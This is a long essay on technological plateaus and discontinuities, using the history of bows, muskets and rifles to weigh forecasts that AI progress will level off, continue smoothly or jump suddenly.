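# Technological plateaus and sudden leaps: what the bow, the rifle and other cases say about a jump in machine intelligence

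## The argument and the terms it needs

Technologies rarely improve at an even pace. Many go through a plateau, a long period in which the best performance on a stated measure barely improves. A few show a discontinuity, a sudden jump equal to many years of progress at the past rate. Economists and management scholars have long disagreed about which pattern is normal. People now use the history of guns, ships and explosives to forecast how artificial intelligence will develop.

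Their forecasts fall into three groups. The levelling-off forecast is that AI systems will approach a limit and stay near it until somebody invents a different method. The smooth-progress forecast is that many small gains will keep adding up, perhaps very quickly, with no break in the trend. The jump forecast is that small gains will at some point combine into a sudden leap that takes machines from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Oddly, the same comparison can be used to support all three forecasts.

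### The bow and the rifle

For thousands of years people made better bows, then the improvements dried up, and the foot soldier's weapon moved on only when the gun replaced the bow. As an argument about AI, the story has four premises:

1. Bows reached a limit, after which better materials and craft bought almost nothing.
2. No series of improvements to a bow produces a rifle.
3. The rifle came from another line of invention, which started from gunpowder and metal tubes.
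4. Intelligence will behave in the same way.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter made much the same argument about transport. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (published in German in 1911 and in English in 1934), he used the word "development" only for changes that no series of infinitesimal steps can produce. A small shop can grow into a department store by continual adaptation, but he wrote that however many mail coaches you add, "you will never get a railway thereby". He also observed that the owners of stage-coaches are generally not the people who build railways. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made a similar argument about AI, comparing today's deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to the early airplane. In his analogy, human-level intelligence "lies on the Moon", and engineers won't reach it by improving the basic architecture.

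A rifle is a different kind of thing from a bow, however much the bow is improved, but that alone gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in performance, which is what the forecasts are about. Writers on innovation often use "discontinuity" to mean a change in kind. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) describes a cycle in which an invention breaks a stable period of incremental change, and ties such breaks to knowledge that the previous paradigm, or basic method, did not use. By that standard the first handgun was a discontinuity, though it was a poor weapon. In the data analysed in *Discovering a Regularity* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2019), a handgun of 1350 fires one shot every two minutes at an effective range of 25 metres, while a longbow of 1180 shoots five arrows a minute at 75 metres. A new line of invention can start out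 performing worse than the old one and overtake it gradually.

Reaching a limit is only one possible explanation for why bows stopped improving. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) collects several explanations for such plateaus in old technologies. Some scholars blame limits of scale or complexity, and others think developers run out of new ways to combine familiar parts. Still others point to abandonment, when developers move on to something else. If abandonment explains the bow's plateau, then the bow stalled partly because the gun had arrived, and the usual story has cause and effect backwards. A plateau alone is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling, an upper limit that physics, the task or the method imposes.

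The premise that intelligence will behave in the same way is the weakest of the four, because it leaves open what the bow stands for, and the history of weapons does not settle that. If the bow is the transformer language model, the design behind current chatbots, then more data and more chips make a better bow, and AI levels off. If the bow is the human mind, limited by a fixed skull and slow nerve cells, then AI is the gun, and guns kept improving after they matched the best archer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is closer to the second view. It assumes that AI has no "human ceiling", partly because many of the systems that already beat people at particular tasks appear to use quite different methods from the ones people use.

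Even someone who is sure that present AI is the bow must still estimate how long the gun will take to arrive. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the wait could be short. If language models stall, he expects the leading companies to try alternatives they already have, and progress to resume where it left off after a few months of confusion. On this view, the bow story becomes a case for smooth progress. His argument assumes that a workable alternative will be close at hand, but the bow had no such alternative for most of its history.

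### S-curves

People who expect AI to level off usually have an S-curve in mind: growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as a limit nears. Its other names are the sigmoid and the logistic curve, and its standard formula is

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here f(t) is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, and k sets the pace of growth. The date t₀ is the inflection point, when performance is half the ceiling and absolute growth is fastest. Percentage growth equals k(1 − f/L), so it falls from the beginning, though at first too slowly to notice. A technology at 1% of its ceiling grows at 99% of its initial percentage rate, and at 10% of its ceiling it still grows at 90% of that rate. The early part of the curve therefore looks exponential, and an observer who has only that data can learn very little about L.

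Every exponential in the physical world must slow eventually, but this doesn't make the date predictable. Ge, Bastani and Bastani ran into this difficulty in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They used scores for 15 leading AI models from the research organisation METR, which rates a model by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR had fitted an exponential to these scores, with a doubling every seven months. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They reasonably presented levelling off as a plausible alternative that the data could not rule out. But the next model released did not follow the flattening curve, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) recounts.

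An S-curve also describes only one method at a time. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which three or four generations of engine pushed upwards. Propeller aircraft improved until they neared their limit, then turbojets took over, and so on until the record reached roughly 3,500 km/h. It stuck there because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next step. As long as new methods keep arriving, a chain of S-curves can look like one steady climb, so performance can keep rising even though each method levels off.

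Up close, progress is less smooth than in any of these formulas. Sood and colleagues tested their Step And Wait model, in which performance stays flat for a while and then steps up, on 25 technologies in six markets. It predicted their paths better than smooth curves did. If steps are that common, a forecaster needs a way to tell a remarkable step from a routine one.

### Measuring a discontinuity

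AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long-running project by a group that studies the future of AI, measures steps in years. The researchers choose a measure of performance, work out its past rate of progress, and ask how long the trend would have needed to deliver the new gain. Then they subtract the time that actually passed:

discontinuity = (gain ÷ past yearly rate) − years elapsed

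In their worked example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took only 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, so this one falls just short of large. It calls a discontinuity robust when a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-formed trend. This test is subjective, but it keeps sparse or noisy records from producing spurious leaps. Only ten events in the collection produced a large robust discontinuity, although the researchers looked for cases that seemed abrupt.

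The size of a discontinuity in years depends on how fast the technology was improving beforehand as well as on how large the improvement was. Had the technology in the example been improving by 20 units a year, the same rise to 800 would have been 10 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of only 5 years. AI Impacts (2019) explains that if nothing happens for a century and then all the progress expected in that century arrives at once, the result does not count as a discontinuity, because the technology has only caught up with its earlier trend. But the researchers also reconsider the trend as new data come in. After a long enough plateau they might reasonably treat the trend as flat, and the same burst would then score very high.

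The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the size of Royal Navy warships. Against a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises, it was only 11 years ahead in tonnage and 13 in displacement.

### Breaks in the trend and growth that is merely fast

A trend can break in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a jump in level, performance leaps past the trend, as the height of the tallest structure did with the Eiffel Tower in 1889. AI Impacts estimates that leap at about 10,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. In a jump in growth rate, the trend becomes much steeper and stays that way, though no single improvement need stand out. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, for example, growth in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per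 hour per year, but no new record came more than ten years early when measured against a straight line through the earlier records. AI may have gone through a milder change in growth rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

Growth can also be fast but continuous. The standard example is the hyperbola, y = C / (T − t), where each doubling takes half as long as the one before and y approaches infinity as t approaches T. No real quantity becomes infinite, but world economic output over the past ten thousand years roughly follows a curve of this kind. The industrial revolution looks like an explosion on a scale of millennia, but it is a continuation of the same curve.

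Small arms show how hard it can be to tell a sharp turn from a steady bend. Kott and colleagues combined muzzle velocity, range, projectile mass and rate of fire into a single score for more than 120 weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles. They found that one smoothly accelerating curve fits the scores from about 1200 to the present. Two exponentials that meet in 1832 fit slightly better, accounting for 96.1% of the variation against 95.5%, but did worse in tests of forecasting. Kott and colleagues preferred the single curve, but they had chosen the weights in the score to get a regular trend, so part of the smoothness comes from the method. Muzzle energy alone rises and falls over the centuries with no obvious pattern.

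Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on what it is measured against. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general AI ability will show no large jumps relative to computing power, research effort and data, but it does not assume the same for calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, research effort could increase so quickly that ability might leap relative to time while staying on trend relative to effort. The pace over time would matter more to the people living through it.

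### Why some technologies leap

Guns improved gradually, as technologies ordinarily do, because they depend on many separate inventions (better powder, locks, barrels, ammunition). Each invention may go quickly from useless to useful, but a gun that lacks the latest one still shoots, only somewhat worse. More generally, if engineers can do something well after a year of work, they can usually do it a little less well after eleven months.

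Powered flight went differently, mostly because so few people were working on it. Within a few years, the Wright brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light enough engine and worked out how to control the machine. In a crowded field, rivals would probably have reached some of those results earlier and one at a time. The task also played a part, since there is little middle ground between a glider and an airplane that stays up.

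An atomic bomb needs more than a critical mass of uranium or plutonium. With less, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out; with more, the reaction runs away. The critical mass is a threshold, a level below which a technology does nothing useful and above which it works. More money and more scientists could have produced the bomb sooner, but they could not have produced a series of weaker bombs that gradually improved until one reached full strength.

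Unlike flight in 1903, AI has companies spending billions of dollars a year on it and employing thousands of researchers, so a slightly worse version of almost any advance is likely to come first. The atomic bomb is therefore the more serious precedent for a jump, but it applies only if intelligence has something like a critical mass. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a jump, thinks it may. In his view, some systems that design better AI would stall after a few improvements, while others just past the threshold would keep improving. Paul Christiano replies that AI able to speed up research a little will come well before AI able to speed it up enormously, so the acceleration will be visible years before it becomes extreme.

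## How firearms replaced the bow

The bow story begins with the premise that bows reached a limit. They did, but the limit lay mostly in the archer's body. A bow is a spring that one person loads with one pull, so an arrow can't carry more energy than the archer put in. If F(b) is the force on the string when the archer has pulled it back to position b, the stored energy is the area under the force curve from the string's resting position to full draw:

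E = ∫ F(b) db

Part of this energy goes to the arrow and the rest stays in the moving limbs and string. Kooi (1983) points out in *On the Mechanics of the Bow and Arrow* that both the force and the length of the pull have physical limits. The archer's arm span limits the length, and the archer's strength limits the greatest force, which archers call the draw weight.

A bow with a draw weight of 170 pounds (about 756 newtons) stores roughly 227 joules if the force rises linearly over a 60-centimetre pull. Low-tech Magazine's *What if We Replace Guns and Bullets with Bows and Arrows?* (2022) gives the energy of an arrow from a bow of that weight as 96 foot-pounds, or 130 joules. Even an ideal bow that held the full 170 pounds through the whole pull and wasted no energy would deliver only about 450 joules.

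Better design could do little about this. The English longbow was a self bow, made from a single piece of wood, usually yew. Across most of Asia, bowyers made composite bows, with a wooden core, horn on the side facing the archer and sinew on the other. Kooi compared several types of bow mathematically, giving each the same draw, draw weight, limb mass and arrow, and found that the fastest shot its arrow only about 20% faster than the slowest. The composite bow's advantages were its materials, which store more energy per kilogram than plain wood, and its short length, which suited riders. Karpowicz (2006), in *Performance of Turkish Bows*, tested composite bows he had made, which reached draw weights of 136 pounds and were no more than 51.5 inches long.

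The crossbow partly overcame the limit set by the archer's strength. A windlass or crank let the shooter bend a much stiffer bow than he could pull by hand, and a catch held the string while he aimed. But cranking took time, and because the string pushed the bolt over a much shorter distance, the bolt left with only about 200 joules.

Within these limits, war bows did become more powerful. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, May 9, 2025 (On Lighter Bows)* (2025), a post on a military history blog, puts the draw weights of reconstructed bows from the late Bronze Age and earliest Iron Age at 40 to 65 pounds, and those of somewhat later ones at 60 to 70. English war bows at their peak drew 100 to 140 pounds, and a few archers managed 200. ACOUP attributes the increase to armour, since heavy bows tire the archer and slow the shooting, which made them worthwhile only once many opponents wore protection.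 The ancient evidence is thin, but it suggests that draw weights rose slowly towards the most a trained archer could manage. Archers needed years of practice to draw the heaviest bows. Skeletons from the *Mary Rose*, an English warship that sank in 1545, have abnormally developed shoulder blades, probably because the men had pulled heavy bows for so long.

### Guns against bows

A gun takes its energy from gunpowder, so the shooter's strength matters much less. The arquebus, the usual handgun of the early sixteenth century, fired when a smouldering cord touched the powder. The musket was a heavier, more powerful version that many musketeers propped on a rest to shoot.

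The best measurements of such weapons come from Krenn, Kalaus and Hall, in *Material Culture and Military History*. In 1988 and 1989, Austrian testers mounted 14 guns from the old armoury at Graz on fixed frames and fired 325 shots. Most of the guns were muskets, and they dated from 1571 to after 1750. The balls left the barrel at an average of 454 metres per second. At that speed a 31-gram musket ball carries about 3,200 joules, some 25 times as much as the arrow from the 170-pound bow. The testers used modern gunpowder, so the guns may have done worse in their own day.

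The table gives rough figures for all four weapons. Those for the crossbow and the arquebus are the least certain.

| | Longbow | Crossbow | Arquebus | Musket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of the shot | 130 J | 200 J | over 2,000 J | about 3,000 J |
| Shots per minute | 10–12 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective range | 75–150 m | similar to longbow | up to 110 m | 90–140 m |
| Time to learn | years | short | weeks to months | weeks to months |

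The extra energy mattered because of armour. ACOUP estimates that a projectile needs 10 to 30 joules to kill an unarmoured person, 40 to 60 to get through thick textile armour, and considerably more to get through mail or a solid breastplate. A strong archer's arrow therefore had plenty of energy to spare against cloth but little against good plate. At Flodden in 1513, the armoured front ranks of the Scottish pikemen advanced through English arrows almost unhurt.

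Good plate also gave some protection against guns. The Graz testers fired a pistol from 8.5 metres at a piece of sixteenth-century horse armour just under 3 millimetres thick. The ball struck with 907 joules and went through the steel, then stopped in the linen behind it. They judged that a wearer would have escaped with bruises. Round balls also lose speed quickly in air. The testers measured a loss of about 2.5 metres per second for every metre of flight. At that rate, a musket ball loses about a quarter of its energy in the first 24 metres.

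The gun's worst failing was its inaccuracy. The testers aimed at a target the size of a standing man, 100 metres away, and six of the ten long guns they assessed scattered their shots so widely that any hits were due to chance. A smooth barrel gives the ball an unpredictable spin, which makes it curve in flight. Only rifling, the spiral grooves in the barrels of later guns, corrected this. Low-tech Magazine cites a 1916 contest in New Jersey in which the five best archers hit a target 121 centimetres across with 88% of their arrows at 55 metres. The comparison favours the bow, since the target had more than twice the area at about half the distance, and the archers were champions who were not under attack. But an English trial of 1793 also found the longbow more accurate than the musket.

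People who shoot both weapons do not always agree about which is more accurate. *Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers* (Bow vs. Musket, 2017) reports that its writer hits more often with a musket, even after shooting many thousands of arrows, because the ball flies nearly flat for the first 50 to 80 yards, while an archer has to judge the distance and allow for the drop. Soldiers also usually shot at formations. In eighteenth-century trials against a target about 30 metres wide, 60% of musket shots hit at 75 metres and 25% at 225 metres. As late as 1846, according to The Independent, the effective range of the British army's common musket was only 100 to 150 yards.

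The longbow shot much faster than the musket, at least until the archer tired or ran out of arrows. English archers carried 25 to 50 arrows each, enough for a few minutes at full speed. Bows also seldom failed, whereas about 15% of musket shots misfired even in the late 1700s, and up to 90% did in wind and rain.

The popular explanation for why the gun replaced the bow is that anyone could learn to use a gun quickly. Hall, who wrote the historical half of the Graz article, thinks the short training deserves consideration, along with a price less than half that of a crossbow. Bow vs. Musket disputes the claim about training. It reviews the English writers who argued over the two weapons in the sixteenth century and finds none who listed quick or cheap training among the gun's advantages. Musketeers had to handle loose powder with a lit cord in one hand, and a careless man could blow up his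 neighbours. They also had to keep their places in complicated formations.

Archery practice cost the state nothing, and fines for skipping it could bring in money. But a plan of 1567 to train 4,000 arquebusiers would have cost £16,656 a year, which is over £4 a man, or about 125 days of an ordinary person's wages. The author later conceded that "cheaper" would have been a better word than "easier" in the title, since a musket takes less strength and is simpler to aim. Training a passable shot probably did take less time with a gun than with a bow, but it cost the government more.

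### England's long changeover

On the Continent, guns mostly replaced crossbows, and the switch was easy because the arquebus shot about as fast, hit much harder and cost less. In *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, the historian Clifford Rogers describes an earlier "Artillery Revolution" during that war (1337–1453), when guns that broke down walls ended the defender's long-standing advantage in sieges. Rulers therefore had a reason to pay for gunpowder weapons while handguns were still poor at stopping men.

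The switch was harder for England, because giving up the longbow meant giving up its rate of fire. English commanders used both bows and firearms for decades. At Pinkie in 1547, English archers and hired foreign arquebusiers fought the Scots. In 1573 the government divided the militia into trained bands, which drilled with pikes and firearms, and a larger untrained body, which had mostly bows.

The dispute reached its height in print in the 1590s. Sir John Smythe defended the longbow in *Certain discourses* (1590). He had fought in France, in the Netherlands and against the Turks, but he rested much of his case on archery's past victories, as Bow vs. Musket's *John Smythe on archers at Ketts Rebellion and the Prayer Book Rebellion* (2016) recounts. He accepted that firearms were better for skirmishes, ambushes and fighting in trenches. Sir Roger Williams, a veteran of the Low Countries, wrote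 in the same year that he would rather have 500 musketeers than 1,500 archers. Bow vs. Musket's *Sir Roger William’s Briefe Discourse of VVarre* (2015) lists as one of his reasons that archers lost the strength to draw their bows after a few months in the field. If he was right, the longbow's performance on a practice ground was a poor guide to its performance in a hungry army.

Humfrey Barwick, who had served at Boulogne in the 1540s, answered Smythe in *A breefe discourse, concerning the force and effect of all manuall weapons*. He said an arquebus could reach about 220 metres and shoot accurately to half that distance. He did not think firearms were easy to master, and reckoned that pikemen trained for six days would be readier than musketeers trained for sixty. Robert Barret, in *The Theorike and Practike of Moderne Warres* (1598), dismissed the old victories with "then was then, and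 now is now". He claimed that a caliver, a gun between the arquebus and the musket in size, reached 400 yards or more, against 240 for a good war arrow. A ball may well have carried that far, but few would have hit anything. In the eighteenth-century trials, only 20% of shots from 300 metres hit the 30-metre target.

The government had already ordered bowmen to be converted into musketeers in 1595, according to MEMOrients' *Turks, Arabs, and Infidels in War Manuals in Early Modern England* (2023). Even so, in 1627 Charles I wanted a quarter of the men on an expedition to France to carry bows, and he did not repeal the law requiring Englishmen to practise archery until 1631. In 1900, a correspondent in The Spectator's *The Longbow and the Musket* still argued that Smythe had been right.

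Soldiers in China kept the bow for much longer. As far as Bow vs. Musket could establish, the armies of the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) trained both archers and matchlock gunners, sometimes on the same ranges. Candidates for military office had to pass archery tests until 1901, long after European armies had exchanged muskets for rifles. The Manchu rulers prized mounted archery as part of their identity. It was also practical, because a rider can shoot a short composite bow far more easily than he can reload a matchlock.

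### Why France and Scotland did not copy the longbow

Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, argue that the longbow was the better weapon but that France and Scotland kept the crossbow for political reasons. A longbow was cheap and easy to make, and a ruler who relied on it had to train large numbers of his subjects to shoot. Ambitious nobles could then turn those subjects into a rebel army. The crossbow carried less of this risk, so a ruler who feared his own nobles would choose it even if it did worse against foreign armies. Allen and Leeson think only England was stable enough to adopt the longbow.

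Their argument assumes that the longbow was the better weapon. They point to a run of English victories between 1332 and 1428, including Halidon Hill in 1333, where by their account 8,000 English beat some 15,000 Scots and lost 14 men. But the Scots were attacking uphill towards men-at-arms, and English knights rode down many of those who fled. In *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*, the historian Kelly DeVries questions whether the longbow itself won such battles. Low-tech Magazine treats the two weapons as equals with different strengths. The crossbow was slower, but its bolt pierced armour better and its user could wear heavier armour. If that is right, France's preference for the crossbow is less puzzling.

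The political half of the argument is also open to doubt. English nobles helped to depose Edward II in 1327 and Richard II in 1399, and England fell into civil war in the 1450s, yet the Crown kept the longbow throughout. Allen and Leeson need England only to have been more stable than its rivals, which is easier to defend but hard to measure. The danger they describe was real. Rebels with longbows fought royal troops in 1549, and Smythe later cited their successes as evidence for the weapon. If rulers did choose weapons partly for their own safety, the date when an army changed over is weak evidence of when the new weapon became better.

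### A leap in energy and slow progress elsewhere

Guns clearly leapt ahead of bows on only one measure, energy per shot. Typical draw weights somewhat more than doubled in the roughly 2,600 years between the late Bronze Age and the fifteenth century. At that pace, the 25-fold rise in energy from longbow to musket would have taken something like 10,000 years, but gunmakers achieved it in a few centuries. That is a large discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale, though not a very robust one, because the earlier trend is estimated from a few reconstructed bows.

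On other measures, guns caught up slowly. Archers could shoot faster than gunners until the nineteenth century, and skilled archers were probably more accurate until rifles became common. The Graz testers found no significant improvement in the musket's ballistics from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, so the musket finished replacing the bow during a plateau in its own ballistic performance. In that period, gunmakers improved firing mechanisms and manufacturing methods, and armies learned to drill large bodies of musketeers.

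The plateau in bows helps explain why firearms replaced them. As plate armour spread, archers who already pulled as hard as they could had no good way to counter it, whereas gunners could use bigger guns and more powder. The plateau doesn't explain the timing, because archers had used composite bows since the Bronze Age and had always been limited by the human arm. Guns came from a separate line of work that began in China, and their first major use in Europe was against walls.

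Once armies had abandoned the bow, they had little reason to pay for better ones, and this also held back its development after 1600. Ledsome, in *Designing a Better Archery Bow*, describes slow change over at least 64,000 years and then rapid change after the Second World War, when new materials and manufacturing methods became available. At a distance-shooting contest in 1948, the American researcher C. N. Hickman outshot many archers whose bows were twice as strong. Kooi describes one of Hickman's bows, which has semicircular limbs that curve away from the archer. This shape makes the bow hard to pull from early in the draw, so it stores more energy for the same peak force. Soldiers of 1500 could have used a bow like that, but it would still have given an arrow only a fraction of a musket ball's energy.

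## How the rifle improved and then levelled off

The musket's long plateau ended in the nineteenth century. Between about 1840 and 1900, a series of inventions gave ordinary soldiers a weapon they could load lying down, fire ten or more times a minute and aim at a man several hundred metres away. The rifle has changed far less since then.

### Accurate but slow to load

Gunsmiths could make accurate guns centuries before armies issued them to most of their men. A bullet that grips the grooves of a rifled barrel comes out spinning, which keeps it on course. According to *The American Rifle*, a marksman's handbook, writers usually date the first rifled shoulder arms to between 1470 and 1500. Most infantrymen still carried smoothbores in 1840.

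The rifle's drawback was that it was slow to load. A musket ball was smaller than the barrel, so a soldier could ram it down in seconds. A rifle ball had to fit tightly enough to grip the grooves, so the rifleman had to force it down the whole length of the barrel, often wrapped in a greased patch. Black powder also left a crust that made each load harder than the last. The American military analyst Trevor Dupuy and his team later estimated that an early nineteenth-century rifleman fired about one shot a minute, compared with three for a soldier with a flintlock musket.

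Slow loading was a bottleneck that kept the rifle's accuracy from improving its overall performance. A rifleman whose shots hit twice as often as a musketeer's, but who fired a third as often, would still hit fewer men. American Battlefield Trust's *A Glossary of Small Arms Across Three Wars* adds that the American long rifle had no bayonet, which made it a poor weapon for men standing in line. It did well in skirmishes and ambushes, where one careful shot at long range was more useful than several quick ones.

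The percussion cap, which armies adopted mainly in the 1830s and 1840s, improved a different part of the gun. In a flintlock, a flint struck sparks into a pan of loose powder, which rain could soak and wind could scatter. The new lock had a hammer that hit a small copper cap containing an explosive, and the flash went straight to the main charge. In a British trial of 1834, the flintlock misfired 922 times in 6,000 shots and the percussion lock 36 times. Far fewer misfires still meant only about 17% more shots going off in good conditions, and the cap did not make a rifle quicker to load.

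The expanding bullet made the rifle faster to load. In the 1820s the French officer Henri-Gustave Delvigne had soldiers flatten the ball with the ramrod until it filled the grooves. In the late 1840s another French officer, Claude-Étienne Minié, produced a pointed bullet with a hollow base. It was narrower than the barrel, so it slid down as easily as a musket ball. When the powder went off, the gas pushed the soft lead base outwards into the grooves. This change in the bullet's shape was enough to give the infantryman a rifle's accuracy at roughly a musket's rate of fire.

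Dupuy thought no other change in weaponry had "a comparable, directly discernable, immediate effect on the battlefield". *The Theoretical Lethality Index is useful for military history*, a post against gun control on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes this judgement and gives an example. In the American Civil War, rifles had as long a range as artillery, so riflemen could shoot the gunners.

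### From the breech-loader to the self-loading rifle

A soldier with a muzzle-loader still had to stand or kneel awkwardly to work his ramrod. With a breech-loader, he opened the rear of the barrel and put the bullet in there, so he could reload while lying behind cover. The bullet could also fit tightly, since nobody had to force it down the barrel. The Prussian needle gun, designed by Johann Nikolaus von Dreyse, closed with a sliding bolt. Its long needle pierced a paper cartridge to reach the explosive primer inside. But hot gas leaked from the joint at the breech, which wasted energy and could burn the shooter's face.

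The metal cartridge, which spread through armies in the 1860s and 1870s, solved this problem. Its brass case held the bullet, powder and primer together. When the rifle fired, the case swelled against the chamber walls and sealed the breech, then shrank enough for the soldier to pull it out. The case also kept the powder dry and was sturdy enough for a mechanism to handle.

Smokeless powder came next, in the 1880s. Black powder turns more than half its mass into solid residue, which makes smoke and fouls the barrel. Smokeless powder turns almost entirely into gas, so it drives a bullet harder and leaves the barrel cleaner. Kott and colleagues give a muzzle velocity of 437 metres per second for the Berdan rifle of 1870, slightly less than the 456 they give for a musket of 1595. SSAA's *Combined Services rifle projectile energy levels* (2021), a list from an Australian shooting association,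 gives 640 metres per second for the 8 mm bullet of 1888 and 869 for the Russian bullet of 1908. After barely changing for almost three centuries, muzzle velocity had doubled in under forty years. Faster bullets fly flatter, so a soldier who misjudges the distance is more likely to hit the target anyway. Faster bullets also needed a hard metal jacket, because plain lead would have torn loose from the barrel's grooves.

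In a rifle with a magazine, a spring pushes a new cartridge into place each time the soldier works the bolt. At first, armies told their men to load single rounds and save the magazine for emergencies, because refilling it was slow. Once soldiers carried cartridges in ready-made packets or clips, they could use the magazine all the time. A self-loading rifle also works the bolt itself, using the recoil or some of the gas from each shot to throw out the empty case and load the next round. *A Summary Report on Contemporary World Small Arms* (Hevert and VonSchwedler, 1982) dates the first working examples to the 1890s.

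Repeating guns were an old idea by then. The Volokh Conspiracy describes a rifle that the inventor Joseph Belton demonstrated in 1777, which fired sixteen rounds without reloading. The American Congress wanted a hundred but found the price too high. A repeater has many small parts that must fit precisely, and craftsmen had to make each one by hand. Armies had to wait until the nineteenth century, when inventors at the federal armouries developed machine tools that could make interchangeable parts, and the cost of building repeaters fell.

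### Dupuy's lethality index

Trevor Dupuy tried to put all these weapons on one scale. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (2017) traces the attempt to a study of 1964, which the US Army commissioned to support its research on tactical nuclear weapons. Dupuy directed it and drew on 58 case studies by 21 authors. His Theoretical Lethality Index is a product of six factors:

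index = shots per hour × targets per shot × chance that a hit disables × range factor × accuracy × reliability

The range factor is 1 + √(effective range in thousands of yards). For a rifle musket (a muzzle-loading rifle with the new bullet), the team assumed 150 shots an hour, one target per shot, a 0.8 chance of disabling a man, a range of 600 yards, accuracy of 0.8 and reliability of 0.9. The product is 150 × 1 × 0.8 × 1.775 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 153, which the team recorded as 154. The 1964 figures for the main infantry weapons are as follows:

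| Weapon | Shots per hour | Index | Multiple of the line above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 100 | 34 | |
| 17th-century musket | 40 | 19 | 0.6 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 110 | 47 | 2.5 |
| Early 19th-century rifle | 40 | 36 | 0.8 |
| Rifle musket, 1850s | 150 | 154 | 4.3 |
| Single-shot breech-loader | 300 | 229 | 1.5 |
| Magazine rifle, 1903 | 600 | 778 | 3.4 |

The old rifle scores lower than the flintlock musket because it fires more slowly, although it is better on every other factor. Faster loading accounts for a factor of 3.75 in the 4.3-fold rise from the old rifle to the rifle musket, and longer range adds only about 15%. From the 1850s to 1903 the index grew fivefold, or roughly 3% a year.

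Whether the rifle musket was a discontinuity depends on the assumed trend. If each muzzle-loader dates from the middle of its century, the index rose by 28 points between 1650 and 1750. At that rate, the next 107 points would have taken about 380 years. They took 100, which puts the rifle musket about 280 years ahead of a linear trend. It was only about 30 years ahead of an exponential trend. Two data points are too few to choose between these trends, so the discontinuity is not robust.

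The inputs are also rough. Dupuy later revised them, and The Volokh Conspiracy gives some of the new values. The flintlock's score fell slightly, to 43, but the 1903 Springfield magazine rifle's fell from 778 to 495. The longbow's chance of disabling a man rose from 0.3 to 0.5. The revised version gives both the rifle musket and the Springfield an effective range of 2,000 metres, which only an exceptional marksman could use. Kott and colleagues put the Berdan rifle's effective range at 270 metres.

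The index also assumes an unusual battle, in which unarmoured men stand close together on an endless flat plain and nobody runs out of ammunition. It ignores the plate armour that gave the early musket its advantage, which helps explain why the longbow scores higher. In *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Models* (1997), the operations researcher James Taylor nevertheless defends consistent scoring as the cornerstone of Dupuy's work, and complains that military analysts never fully appreciated Dupuy.

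Actual casualties did not follow the index. Dupuy's team estimated that each musket in the Napoleonic Wars caused 0.139 casualties per day of battle, each rifle musket in the American Civil War 0.131, and each magazine rifle in the First World War 0.060. These estimates are crude, but they fit a broader pattern. The Dupuy Institute's *What Is The Relationship Between Rate of Fire and Military Effectiveness?* (2016) reports that casualty rates in land battles have fallen since the seventeenth century, apart from a rise in the early and middle nineteenth. Armies responded to deadlier weapons by spreading out. The area that 100,000 soldiers occupied grew about 4,000-fold between antiquity and the late twentieth century. An improvement in a weapon may therefore not show in the results of battles, because the enemy adapts.

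### Breech-loaders and the war of 1866

AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) briefly examines a suggestion that the breech-loader was a possible leap in military strength. It checks the rate of fire and finds that it probably did not jump. The best candidate for a jump was the Ferguson rifle, which British troops used in America in 1777. It fired about six rounds a minute, as did the Dreyse needle gun of 1841, but well-trained soldiers with muskets already managed about four.

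If the standard infantry weapon went from one shot a minute in 1595 to four in 1777, a straight line would take about 120 more years to reach the Ferguson's six. But the Ferguson was expensive and broke easily, so few soldiers had one. Expensive, fragile revolvers already existed, so the Ferguson was not a leap when compared with every working gun. If only guns carried by whole armies count, the comparison has to use the needle gun, which came later, when the trend line was already higher. AI Impacts reasonably concluded that the evidence fits continuous growth. It did not investigate whether breech-loaders caused a jump in military strength.

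In Prussia's war with Austria in 1866, the Prussian infantry had the needle gun, and the Austrians had the Lorenz, a muzzle-loading rifle that was accurate at longer range. Prussia won in seven weeks. At Königgrätz, the decisive battle, it lost about 9,000 men, while the Austrians and their Saxon allies lost about 44,000, roughly half of them prisoners. Even without the prisoners, Austrian and Saxon losses were more than twice Prussia's.

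The needle gun's effect depended heavily on Austrian tactics. After French bayonet attacks had beaten them in 1859, Austrian commanders trained their infantry to charge in dense columns. A column needs about two and a half minutes to cover 300 metres at a quick march. In that time a defender can fire about six shots with a muzzle-loader or fifteen with a needle gun. Prussian soldiers could also fire the needle gun lying down. It would have mattered much less if the Austrians had stayed at a distance and used the longer range of their Lorenz rifles.

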